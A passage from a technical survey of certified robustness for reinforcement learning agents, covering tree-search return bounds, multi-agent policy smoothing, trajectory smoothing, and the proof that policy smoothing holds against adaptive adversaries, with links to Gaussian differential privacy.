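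That assumption conflicts with the paper's threat model, in which the attacker perturbs every observation. The clean trajectory alone then has 200 attackable states, and the tree may have thousands. With N = 20, the confidence is about 36%, and with N = 100 it is 0.6%. Even these figures are too high, because each radius depends on at least two sampled values, so its guaranteed confidence is at most 90%. For 20 states, the guaranteed confidence is then at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The certificates are probably far more reliable than this, but the proof does not guarantee a higher confidence.

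A stricter error rate solves this problem. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of N statements fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not they are independent. Setting α to 0.05/N therefore gives at least 95% confidence that all N hold. The correction in Hoeffding's inequality grows only slowly as α shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of α. Keeping the correction at its present size requires increasing the number of noisy copies in proportion to ln(1/α).

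| States N | Confidence at α = 0.05 | α needed for 95% overall | Noisy copies per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 0.0025 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0005 | 25,400 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.00025 | 27,700 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.000005 | 40,700 |

The table counts one possible error per state. With three sampled values per state, a tree of 10,000 states would need about 44,400 copies instead of 40,700. The repair therefore multiplies the computation by a little over four, so a five-day search would take about three weeks. If the search kept 10,000 copies instead, an action would need a lead of about 5% of the range to have any certified radius, up from 2.4%, and more states would branch. Both options require setting a maximum for N before the search begins, because the final N is unknown until the search ends.

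### Results on Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues ran the search on 200-step episodes of both games. In Freeway, the agent can make only a few crossings in that time, so the bounds are small whole numbers. At ε = 0.001, the SA-DQN agent trained with the convex relaxation was guaranteed at least 3 points with a noise level of 0.005, but only 1 point with much stronger noise. Weak noise is enough against such a small attack and harms the agent's play less.

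Larger attacks call for more noise, but too much noise weakens the bound. RADIAL-DQN had the best bounds in Freeway. At ε = 1.2, it was guaranteed 2 points with σ = 0.75 and 1 point with σ = 1.0. At ε = 1.5, it was guaranteed 1 point with σ = 1.5, while σ = 4.0 gave a vacuous bound of zero. An ε of 1.2 lets the attacker move one number in the observation across its whole range, from 0 to 1, at each of the 200 steps.

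Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents with projected gradient descent from the same initial states. Over a wide range of ε, the attacked agent scored exactly the certified return, so no method could have proved a higher bound there. Where the two differed, either the attack was too weak or the bound was too loose, and the experiment does not show which. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certified returns.

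In Pong, the search gave bounds above zero only for small noise levels and small attacks. Even the highest possible values were low. In the two rallies that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the agent won a point about every 80 steps, and at that rate it would win only two or three points in a 200-step episode. The weak states probably account for much of the difficulty, because the search has to follow several moves from each of them, even though most of these moves don't affect the score.

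Running times ranged from a few hours to four or five days, depending on how large the tree became. The agents with the largest radii take the least time to certify at a given ε, because fewer of their states branch.

### Teams of agents

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to cooperative teams, in which each agent receives its own observation and chooses its own action, but all share one reward. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, so four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions at every step.

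Mu and colleagues' smoothed policy gives each agent the action that its network picks most often on noisy copies of its observation. The radius of Cohen and colleagues then applies to each agent separately, and the team's radius at a given state is the smallest among its agents. Mu and colleagues prefer this vote to averaging Q-values because a team's network trains on the assumption that every agent plays its best action, so it predicts the reward poorly when some agents play badly.

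A team of N agents playing T steps requires N × T statistical tests, each checking whether an agent's most frequent action under noise has a probability above one half. If every test has error rate α, the chance of at least one error at a single step can be as high as Nα. Mu and colleagues first suggest testing each agent at α/N, another use of the union bound. They consider this too strict because it leaves many sound radii uncertified, so they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead.

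This procedure sorts the p-values of the tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most kα/N, where k is its place in the order. It accepts that test and all those before it. Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.2, with α = 0.01. Testing each agent at α/N = 0.0025 certifies only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure certifies the first three.

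The gain comes from a weaker guarantee. The procedure limits the expected share of its certificates that are false, while the union bound limits the chance that any are false. One false certificate can invalidate a bound on the team's return, so bounding the return requires the stricter kind of guarantee.

Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by the agent's importance, which is the Q-value of the team's joint action minus the average Q-value when that agent's action varies and the others stay fixed. An agent whose choice hardly affects the reward gets a small factor and passes the test easily. This is sensible, since a changed action that doesn't lower the reward is harmless, but it weakens the proof. The factor comes from the learned network, which Mu and colleagues distrust when agents act badly, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make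 every corrected p-value ten times as large without changing the agents' behaviour.

To bound the team's return, the search considers one action for each agent that passes the test and the two most frequent actions for each agent that fails, then runs every combination. If four agents all fail at a state, that state produces 2⁴ = 16 branches. CROP-LoRE gives a bound for each attack size, but this search outputs a single pair: the lowest return in the tree and the smallest radius found during the search.

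The published algorithm tests each agent at the full α in every state, without correcting for the number of agents or states. The team experiments use α = 0.01. With four agents and 100 states, that guarantees only about a 2% probability that all 400 tests hold. The radius for an agent with two possible actions is also too large. Within it, those two actions together keep more than half of the votes, but a third action can still win, for example with 49% against 26% and 25%, and the search would miss that branch.

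Mu and colleagues tested the method on two small games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. They compared teams trained with VDN, which adds up the agents' separate values, and QMIX, which combines them through a more complex network. Each entry in the table gives the certified return and the perturbation size up to which it holds.

| Game and training | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
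|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 79.84 up to 0.0117 | 79.84 up to 0.0221 | 79.84 up to 0.0309 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 19.96 up to 0.0144 | 19.96 up to 0.0369 | 19.96 up to 0.0384 |
| Switch, VDN | 19.4 up to 0.0147 | 14.4 up to 0.0284 | 14 up to 0.036 |
| Switch, QMIX | −20 up to 0.0173 | −20 up to 0.0233 | −20 up to 0.038 |

The paper reports a radius of 0.284 for VDN on Switch at σ = 0.06. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0284, since no radius can exceed about 0.2 with 10,000 samples at that noise level.

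In Checkers, the attacked teams scored exactly the certified return at every noise level. On Switch, the VDN team scored 19.4 under attack at σ = 0.06, five points above its bound. The QMIX team scored exactly its guaranteed −20, but that guarantee has no practical value, since the VDN team scored 19.4 in the same game.

Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN earns more reward but is less robust. In Checkers, one VDN agent had much larger radii than its partner. They attribute this to the training method, which lets one agent settle for a simple strategy once the other has learned a useful one. The pattern is less clear on Switch, because the VDN team has the larger radius at σ = 0.06 if the misprint is corrected.

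The method also works for one agent. On 200-step episodes of Freeway with the two SA-DQN agents, Mu and colleagues obtained higher bounds than CROP-LoRE using the same search structure. Part of the gain comes from counting votes instead of averaging Q-values, and part comes from leaving out every action that received no votes. The second step is less secure, because an action with no votes among 10,000 copies may still have a true share of up to 0.03% at 95% confidence, and a perturbation of length 2σ could raise that share to about 8%.

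## Smoothing a whole trajectory: CROP-GRE and the adversary who adapts

CROP-GRE, Wu and colleagues' third method, bounds the return without certifying single actions or building a tree. It treats the whole episode, such as the 500 observations of a game, as one input and applies the smoothing argument to that. The agent uses the single-draw policy, which adds one noise sample to each observation. Wu and colleagues play many noisy episodes, record the returns, and calculate how far an attack could lower the average or median return.

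This avoids several restrictions of CROP-LoRE. The environment can be random and never has to return to an earlier state. The sampled episodes can begin in different states, so the bound does not depend on a single initial state. In CartPole, CROP-GRE covers all 200 steps, whereas CROP-LoRE's search stopped after 10. However, CROP-GRE bounds only the average or median total reward over many episodes, and it covers only oblivious adversaries, who fix every perturbation before the episode begins.

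### The return as a function of one long vector

Joining the perturbations of an episode end to end gives one long vector δ. For 500 four-frame observations of Pong, it has about 14 million entries. Let F(δ) be the return when the attacker adds these perturbations to the agent's observations. Adding fresh noise to every observation is the same as adding one long noise vector Δ to δ, so the average return under attack is

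F̃(δ) = E[F(δ + Δ)]

This is again the average of a bounded function under Gaussian noise. By differentiating it, Wu and colleagues show that F̃ changes by at most L for each unit of distance that δ moves, where

L = √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) / σ

and J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. With a per-step budget of ε, δ is at most ε√H long, which gives the expectation bound:

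average return under attack ≥ F̃(0) − Lε√H

The method estimates F̃(0) from the sampled episodes and subtracts a Hoeffding correction for sampling error.

In Pong, returns run from −21 to 21, a range of 42 points. With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.005 and H = 500 steps, ε√H is 0.112, or 1.12σ. The bound subtracts 42 × 0.798 × 1.12 ≈ 37.5 points. An agent that averages 4 points without an attack is therefore guaranteed an average of at least −33.5, which is vacuous because no game can end below −21. Under the largest attacks Wu and colleagues plot for Pong, the guarantee falls to about −120. They consider the bound too loose for practical use.

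The bound is loose partly because it falls in a straight line at the average's steepest possible rate, even past the lowest possible score. L is also twice as large as necessary, since measuring returns from the middle of their range would halve it. Applying the Φ⁻¹ conversion that CROP-LoAct uses for Q-values would raise the bound in the example from −33.5 to about −13, the best bound possible from the average and the range alone. The range could be narrower, though, because Wu and colleagues take it from the rules of the game, and 500 steps are too few for either side to reach 21 points.

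### From the average to the median

The percentile bound uses the whole distribution of returns, so it does not need J_min or J_max. For a chosen percentile p, let

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

Then the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack.

The proof applies the half-space argument to a yes-or-no question. Let y be the p′-th percentile of the unattacked returns, so that at most a share p′ of episodes end below y. Whether an episode ends below y depends on the long vector of noise and perturbations. Shifting that vector by ε√H can raise the share to at most

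Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + ε√H/σ) = p

At most a fraction p of attacked episodes therefore end below y, so y is a lower bound on their p-th percentile. Wu and colleagues adapted this technique from work on object detectors.

CROP sets p to 50% in its experiments, so the bound is on the median return. It sorts the returns of 10,000 noisy episodes and picks one low enough to be at or below the true p′-th percentile with 95% confidence. The table shows this calculation for σ = 0.1 and 500 steps.

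| ε | ε√H/σ | p′ | Return that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.12 | 13.2% | about the 1,260th lowest |
| 0.010 | 2.24 | 1.3% | about the 110th lowest |
| 0.015 | 3.35 | 0.04% | the lowest |
| 0.016 | 3.58 | 0.02% | none |

The bound is always a return the agent obtained in one of the sampled games, so in Pong and Freeway it is a whole number of points.

The last row shows a limit on the attacks the method can certify. If p′ is below about 0.03%, even the lowest of 10,000 returns may lie above the target percentile, and the method gives no bound. For the median over 500 steps, this happens once ε exceeds about 0.153σ. Running a hundred times as many episodes would raise the limit by only about a third, to 0.20σ. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the horizon, so an episode four times as long halves it. In the driving simulation, where episodes last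 30 steps, the limit is about 0.63σ.

A median guarantee allows half of all games to end below the bound. Setting p to 10% would give a bound that at least nine games in ten reach, but lower the limit on ε to about 0.096σ.

### What an attacker learns during the game

Both bounds compare noise centred on zero with the same noise centred on δ. This requires a single δ that does not depend on the noise. But an attacker can wait to see the agent's first action before choosing the second perturbation. That action depends on the first noise sample, so the second perturbation can too, and the noise then has no fixed centre.

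Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step episode in which the true observations are always the same. At the first step, the attack only shifts a round Gaussian cloud of noisy observations, as it does with a single image. The agent's action then reveals something about its noisy observation, which the attacker uses to choose the second perturbation. Across many episodes, the pairs of noisy observations no longer form a round cloud, so the proof of Cohen and colleagues, which requires two round clouds of equal spread, does not apply.

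A small game shows how much an attacker can gain in this way. The agent receives two observations, both with true value 0, and adds noise with standard deviation σ to each. The agent wins if the first noisy value is positive and the second is below c, or if the first is negative and the second is above −c. With c = 1.28σ, the agent wins 90% of unattacked games. The attacker has an episode budget of B = σ.

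An oblivious adversary has to guess which rule will apply. If it uses the whole budget to push the second value up, the agent's chance of winning falls to 61% when the first value is positive but rises to 99% when it is negative, for an average of 80%. The best fixed plan also pushes the first value up by about 0.45σ, which makes it positive in 67% of games. That leaves about 0.89σ for the second value, and the agent wins 76% of the time.

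An adaptive adversary leaves the first observation alone and waits for the agent's first action. If that action reveals the sign, the attacker pushes the second value up by σ after a positive value and down by σ after a negative one. The agent's chance of winning is then the same in both cases:

Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 61%

This attack moves half of the cloud up and the other half down, which raises the standard deviation of the second noisy value from σ to about 1.41σ. A fixed shift cannot change the standard deviation.

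The formula for fixed perturbations also gives a lower bound of 61% here, so the adaptive adversary reaches the bound but does not go below it. However, the formula's proof does not cover adaptive adversaries. We need a different argument to show that they can't do more damage than the bound allows in any game, and Kumar and colleagues provide one.

In their main text, Wu and colleagues present the expectation bound as valid for all perturbations within ε, but in an appendix they acknowledge that CROP-GRE "cannot be applied against an adaptive attacker". They explain that the method needs the noise of every step beforehand. More exactly, the attacker's perturbations must not depend on that noise. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduces the later method ReCePS, describes their work as certifying the policy at each step against a non-adaptive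 adversary. However, their step-by-step methods, CROP-LoAct and CROP-LoRE, also cover adaptive adversaries.

The restriction to oblivious adversaries excludes most of the usual attacks. An ordinary gradient attack on Pong computes each perturbation from the current frame. That frame shows the paddle's position, which depends on the agent's earlier moves and therefore on the earlier noise. An oblivious adversary would have to choose the perturbation for frame 300 without knowing where the ball and paddle will be. Someone who tampers with the camera only once, before the game, would be an oblivious adversary.

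### Certified medians in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues tested CROP-GRE on the same agents as CROP-LoAct, running 10,000 noisy episodes of 500 steps for each agent and noise level. Most of these experiments finished within three hours, while the search took up to five days. The noisy episodes do not depend on the attack size ε, so the same 10,000 returns can give a bound for every ε up to a limit. That limit depends on the noise level σ, so the user needs some idea of the attack size when choosing σ.

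The next table gives the limit on ε for the median at a range of noise levels, using these settings. The last column converts this limit into a change to one pixel of every observation, measured in the 255 brightness levels of an ordinary image.

| σ | Largest ε with a bound | Change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0008 | 0.2 levels |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.4 levels |
| 0.03 | 0.0046 | 1.2 levels |
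| 0.1 | 0.015 | 4 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 20 levels |
| 1.0 | 0.153 | 39 levels |

In Freeway, the certified medians at σ = 0.005 were roughly between 4 and 8 points. As the noise increased, the bounds dropped sharply for the ordinary DQN and the agents trained on noisy or attacked frames, but hardly fell for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, even when ε grew along with σ. RADIAL-DQN did best. At σ = 1.0, RADIAL-DQN's certificate covers perturbations of length up to 0.153 at every step, slightly less than the 0.168 used in Huang and colleagues' attack.

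The two SA-DQN agents had the best bounds in Pong, each at a different noise level. Noise levels between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every agent, as they had for single actions, but at those levels the limit on ε is at most 0.0046, or about one brightness level in one pixel of each observation. The proof depends only on the total length of the perturbations, so it also covers an attack planned in advance that puts the whole perturbation into one observation. At σ = 0.03, this allows a change of about 26 levels in one pixel, once per episode.

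Stronger noise raises the limit on ε but makes the agents play much worse. At σ = 0.1, the certified medians in Pong lay roughly between −13 and −10, so an agent could still lose heavily within the guarantee. These scores count the points the agent loses, whereas the bounds from CROP-LoRE treat a missed ball as zero. Wu and colleagues consider the limit on ε "usually sufficiently large". That is plausible for Freeway, where the best agents tolerate strong noise, but not for Pong.

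To see how tight the bounds are, Wu and colleagues plotted them beside the returns of agents under attack. They ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on every observation, within the budget ε. The attacked returns never fell below the certified ones, and the percentile bound was much closer to them than the expectation bound. But the theorem does not cover these attacks, which are adaptive because they respond to the current frame. They are also far from the worst adaptive attack, because they target each move separately, without planning ahead like the attacker in the two-step game.

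## Policy smoothing: the proof against an adaptive adversary

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that covers adaptive adversaries, which the proof of CROP-GRE does not. Their theorem concerns any event that either happens or doesn't happen in an episode, such as winning a point or reaching a return of 10. Suppose an agent with the single-draw policy achieves the event with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Under any adaptive adversary with episode budget B, the probability is still at least

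Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is the formula for a single image, with the episode budget replacing the length of one perturbation. It contains neither the number of pixels nor the number of steps. An agent that wins 95% of its points without an attack will win at least 74% when B equals σ, 36% at 2σ and 9% at 3σ.

| Probability without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 12% | 1.5% |
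| 95% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The theorem also limits how much an attacker can raise the probability of a bad event. If the event has probability at most p without an attack, its probability under attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). A crash that happens in 1% of unattacked episodes can happen in at most about 9% of attacked episodes when B = σ, and about 37% when B = 2σ.

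### What the attacker may know

Kumar and colleagues model an episode as an exchange between two systems. System A contains the environment and the agent's network, and system B contains the attacker and the source of noise. Each time step t has three stages:

1. System A sends a token τ_t, which contains the current state, the observation and the agent's previous action.
2. The attacker reads this token and everything exchanged before it, then chooses the perturbation δ_t.
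3. System B draws fresh Gaussian noise Δ_t and returns the sum η_t = δ_t + Δ_t. The agent's network acts on the true observation plus this offset.

After the last step, the full record of tokens and offsets determines whether the event happened.

This attacker sees the true state of the game, and it can calculate the noise of every earlier step by subtracting its own perturbation from the offset. It may also use its own random numbers. But its perturbations must stay within the budget B however the episode unfolds, and it must choose δ_t before system B draws Δ_t.

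The theorem fails if the attacker knows a step's noise before choosing the perturbation. Such an attacker could wait for a step at which the noisy observation lay just short of a decision boundary, then push it across with a very small perturbation. The agent therefore needs noise that the attacker cannot predict, and the certificate would not hold if the attacker knew the seed of the agent's random number generator.

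The theorem places almost no restrictions on system A. Each token may depend on all earlier tokens and offsets, so the theorem doesn't need the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also covers random environments, agents that see only part of the state, and agents with a memory, such as a Pong agent that stores its last few noisy frames and reuses them.

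### Reducing every attack to one shift

When the attacker adapts, the noisy observations of an episode no longer follow the isotropic Gaussian distribution that the proof for a single image requires. Kumar and colleagues avoid describing the new distribution by replacing an arbitrary attacker with a series of simpler ones, showing at each step that the lower bound still holds for the original attacker. The last attacker makes a single fixed shift, to which the half-space argument applies.

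The proof first removes the attacker's own randomness. When a random attacker chooses among several perturbations, at least one of them makes the event no more likely than the average over all of them. If one perturbation leaves the agent a 70% chance and another leaves 60%, an attacker who flips a coin between them leaves 65% and would do better by always choosing the second. Fixing such a choice at every step gives an attacker whose perturbation is determined by the record so far.

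For such an attacker, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the worst event. It consists of the records with the lowest ratio of their probability density under attack to their density without one, up to a total probability of p. The ratio is simpler than it looks. The attacker influences the environment only through the offsets, so given the record so far, each token has the same probability with and without the attack. These factors cancel, and the ratio is

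exp( Σ δ_t·η_t / σ² − Σ ‖δ_t‖₂² / (2σ²) )

where both sums run over the steps of the episode. This is the ratio from the proof for one image, with a term for each step. The cancellation would fail if the attacker could also move the real ball, so the theorem covers observation perturbations only.

Next, the attacker uses the rest of its budget at the last step. Once everything before the last noise vector is fixed, the worst event is a half-space for that vector. Lengthening the last perturbation moves the noise distribution further out of the half-space, so the event cannot become more likely. The published construction stretches the last perturbation to the required length, which is impossible if that perturbation is zero. In that case, the worst event doesn't depend on the last noise vector, so the attacker can use the rest of its budget in any direction without changing the event's probability.

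The main step of the proof merges the last two perturbations, δ_{H−1} and δ_H. Since the attacker now spends its whole budget, the length of δ_H is

√( B² − ‖δ₁‖₂² − … − ‖δ_{H−1}‖₂² )

The attacker knows this length as soon as it has chosen δ_{H−1}, before system B draws the noise for that step, so only the direction of δ_H can depend on that noise. But rotating Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate doesn't change its distribution, so Kumar and colleagues can rotate δ_H onto the first coordinate axis without changing the worst-case probability.

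After this change, both perturbations are fixed vectors given the record up to step H−1. The last two noise vectors jointly follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, and the worst event is a half-space in their joint space. Its probability under attack depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations, which is the length of the vector formed by joining them. Two perturbations of lengths 0.03 and 0.04 therefore do the same damage in the worst case as a single one of length 0.05. Kumar and colleagues put this single perturbation at step H−1 and leave step H unperturbed. This replacement preserves the worst event's probability under attack and its probability without the attack.

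The proof then merges the new perturbation with the one at step H−2, and repeats this back to the first step. This leaves an attacker who shifts one coordinate of the first observation by B and does nothing afterwards. Of all events that have probability p without the attack, the one whose probability this attack reduces most is that the first noise coordinate falls below σΦ⁻¹(p). Its probability under the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), which proves the theorem.

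Each merge changes the worst event along with the attacker, and the final event is unrelated to Pong. The proof shows only that no event with probability p can lose more probability under any attack than this artificial event loses under a single shift. It doesn't show that the best attack on a Pong agent puts the whole perturbation into the first frame, when the ball may be far from the paddle.

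### A shorter proof

The density ratio also leads to a more direct proof. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) write it out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* for a related problem, in which a controller draws candidate actions from a Gaussian distribution and the attacker shifts the mean. The same calculation works for perturbed observations.

Let S be the sum of δ_t·η_t over the episode. If the attacker always spends exactly its budget, the squared lengths add up to B² and the density ratio becomes

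exp( S/σ² − B²/(2σ²) )

It depends on the record only through the single number S. To find how S behaves without an attack, imagine an attacker who computes its perturbations at each step but never applies them. The offsets are then pure noise. At step t, the attacker has already settled on δ_t when system B draws Δ_t, so the product δ_t·Δ_t is normal with mean zero and variance σ²‖δ_t‖₂². For any number λ, it follows that

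E[ exp( λδ_t·Δ_t − λ²σ²‖δ_t‖₂²/2 ) | record before Δ_t ] = 1

Multiplying these factors over all steps, and taking the expectations from the last step back to the first, gives a total expectation of 1. The squared lengths always sum to B², so the second term in the exponent adds up to a constant, and

E[ exp(λS) ] = exp( λ²σ²B²/2 )

This is the moment generating function of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σB. No other distribution has the same one, so S has this distribution however the attacker adapts.

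For example, let σ = 1 and B = 1, and suppose each observation is a single number. The attacker shifts the first observation by 0.6. If the first noise value is positive, it uses the rest of its budget to shift the second observation by 0.8, and otherwise it shifts the third by 0.8. S is then 0.6 times the first noise value plus 0.8 times the second or third. The first noise value determines which of the two is used, but both have the same distribution and are independent of the first. So S is normal with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

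The attack multiplies the density of S by the ratio above, which moves its mean from 0 to B² and leaves its standard deviation at σB. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst event with probability p is that S is at most σBΦ⁻¹(p). Under attack, this has probability

Φ( (σBΦ⁻¹(p) − B²) / (σB) ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

The proof needs one more step if the attacker sometimes leaves part of its budget unused, because S may then not be normal. In the example, suppose the attacker uses the 0.8 only after a positive first value and otherwise stops. Khilji and colleagues add an imaginary, unobserved Gaussian variable at the end of the episode and let the attacker use the remainder on it, so the total is always exactly B². The bound then holds for all events in the enlarged episode, including those that don't depend on the extra variable. The proof also covers random attackers, because the record can include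 their random numbers from the start.

The event can concern something other than a score. Khilji and colleagues applied their version to a simulated navigation task, where the event was the controller causing no safety cost before it reached the goal or 500 steps had passed. One controller did this in 211 of 256 unattacked runs, which gave a lower confidence limit of 69.4% on the event's probability. If an attack shifts the centres of the controller's candidate actions by at most 0.02 in total, the probability stays above 65.7%. However, in 133 of the 211 safe runs, the controller ran out of time without reaching the goal.

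### CROP-GRE's bounds also hold

An attacker with per-step budget ε has an episode budget of at most ε√H. Setting B = ε√H in the theorem gives CROP-GRE's percentile formula and shows that it also holds against adaptive adversaries. The medians that Wu and colleagues certified for Freeway and Pong therefore need no correction.

The expectation bound also holds, even in the tighter form that subtracts half as much. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the probability of exceeding any given score falls by at most B/(σ√(2π)). The average return therefore falls by at most B/(σ√(2π)) times the range of returns.

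### The same theorem in differential privacy

A closely related problem is how to publish statistics about a group of people without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. Differential privacy is a standard for doing this, usually met by adding noise to each published number. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) measures the protection by how hard it is to tell which of two datasets, differing in one person's record, produced the published numbers. A procedure has privacy level μ if this is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ.

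Policy smoothing is the same problem with an attacked and an unattacked episode in place of the two datasets. A perturbation δ_t under noise σ has privacy level ‖δ_t‖₂/σ. The levels for individual steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the whole episode has privacy level B/σ. If an event has probability p in one episode, it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) in the other.

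The proof depends on how much the attacker may adapt. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial adaptivity, where each query to the data may depend on earlier answers but its privacy parameters are set in advance, from full adaptivity, where those parameters may depend on earlier answers too.

With a per-step budget, the proof only has to handle partial adaptivity, because the bound for each step is ε/σ whatever the attacker has seen. The composition theorem of Dong and colleagues covers this case and gives a total bound of ε√H/σ. It appeared two years before CROP and would have been enough to extend CROP-GRE to adaptive adversaries. With an episode budget, the proof has to handle full adaptivity, because the attacker decides during the game how much of the budget to use at each step.

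Two groups independently proved the fully adaptive result for Gaussian privacy in 2022, after Kumar and colleagues had proved the equivalent statement for agents. In *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Smith and Thakurta (2022) generate the entire exchange from one normal variable W, whose mean is 0 for one dataset and μ for the other. After rescaling so that μ = 1, they answer a query of cost m_t with

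m_t W + U_t

All answers share W, which would make them correlated, but the extra noise U_t has exactly the opposite correlations. With U_t added, the answers look independent, each with fresh noise. Computing U_t requires only the costs up to step t, so the procedure works even if the analyst makes up each query during the exchange. Nobody can learn more from the whole exchange than from W. W has the same role as the single shift at the end of Kumar and colleagues' proof.

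Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, instead track a quantity that combines the privacy already lost with the most that could still be lost under the remaining budget. They show that this quantity's expected value never rises from one step to the next, so the final loss cannot exceed the initial budget.

Regehr and colleagues show that full adaptivity usually weakens the privacy guarantee when the accounting tracks exactly how much each query reveals. Suppose an analyst asks one query and then, depending on the answer, one of two others. Each of the two sequences may stay within the privacy budget, while choosing between them after the first answer exceeds it. This can happen when neither of the two later queries is more revealing than the other in every respect. It cannot happen with Gaussian noise, because a single number,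 μ, ranks all queries by how much they reveal.

An agent that used a different kind of noise would therefore need its own proof against adaptive attackers, even if a bound for oblivious ones were available. The bound for adaptive attackers may be only modestly weaker. For a common type of privacy budget and queries that treat the two datasets symmetrically, Regehr and colleagues prove that the loss from adaptivity grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

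Privacy theory also permits the defender to adapt. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, first derive the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues from Gaussian differential privacy, then extend it to image classifiers that look at the same picture several times. In their defence, a network takes a first noisy look and computes a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the image. A second noisy look at the masked image then helps to decide the class. With noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the radius is the same as for one look with noise level

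1 / √( 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² )

At equal class probabilities, two looks with noise √2σ each therefore give the same radius as one look with noise σ, even though the second look depends on the first. On ImageNet, the method raised the share of images certified correctly by up to 1.6 percentage points.

The attacker in this setting perturbs the image once, and Lyu and colleagues fix the noise levels in advance. They suggest tools from fully adaptive privacy for defences that set their noise levels as they run. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one such tool, a privacy filter, to certify a classifier that reconstructs the image from pure noise in many guided steps. The filter lets each step depend on earlier results as long as the total privacy loss stays below a preset limit.

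### A game that attains the bound

Kumar and colleagues show that no proof can give a better guarantee from the same p, σ and B, by constructing a game in which the attacker reaches the bound exactly. The game lasts one step. The agent looks only at the first coordinate of its noisy observation and compares it with a threshold σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value. If the noisy value is at or below the threshold, the agent takes the action that earns the reward. Otherwise, it takes one that earns nothing.

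Without an attack, the agent earns the reward with probability p. An attacker who raises the first coordinate by B moves the centre of the noise closer to the threshold by that amount, or past it. The probability of the reward becomes

Φ( (σΦ⁻¹(p) − B)/σ ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This adversary needs no information from the game, so it is oblivious. The best possible guarantee is therefore the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries. Adapting may still help a great deal in a particular game, as it did in the two-step game.

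A tighter bound has to use more information about the environment or the agent's network. Policy smoothing uses none, so it can certify any agent in any game, but its bound must also hold for games as fragile as this one. Real agents may lose much less reward than the bound implies.

### From probabilities to an expected return

The theorem bounds the probability of one event, while users often want a guarantee on the average return. Kumar and colleagues obtain one by applying the theorem to every possible score. If J_min is the lowest possible return and J_max the highest, the average return is

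J_min + ∫ P(return > x) dx

with x running from J_min to J_max. Replacing each probability by its lower bound gives

average return under attack ≥ J_min + ∫ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(return > x)) − B/σ ) dx

where P now refers to episodes without an attack. When all scores are whole numbers, the integral is a sum. Consider a game with scores from 0 to 3, in which the unattacked agent gets at least 1 point in 95% of episodes, at least 2 in 80% and all 3 in 50%.

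| Score | Without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| at least 2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| average score | 2.25 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The best bound from the average score of 2.25 and the range alone is 1.12 at B = σ and 0.28 at B = 2σ. Using the distribution of scores raises these bounds to 1.34 and 0.51. Knowing the distribution can never make the bound worse, because the function that turns a probability into its lower bound is convex, so the average of the bounds at different scores is at least as high as the bound computed from the average probability.

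In practice, the probabilities come from sampled episodes and need a correction. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality corrects all of them at once. With m episodes and error rate α, the observed share of episodes above every threshold lies within

√( ln(2/α) / (2m) )

of the true probability, and all these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − α. For 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.0136, however many different scores are possible. Subtracting it from each probability in the example lowers the bound at B = σ from 1.34 to 1.27.

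The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin for every probability. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give a confidence limit for one probability at a time, are much narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1, but each needs a stricter error rate for all the limits to hold at once. For CartPole, where the score can take any value up to 200, Kumar and colleagues divide the 5% error rate by 200. They found that this gave slightly better certificates than the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which they use for full games of Pong.

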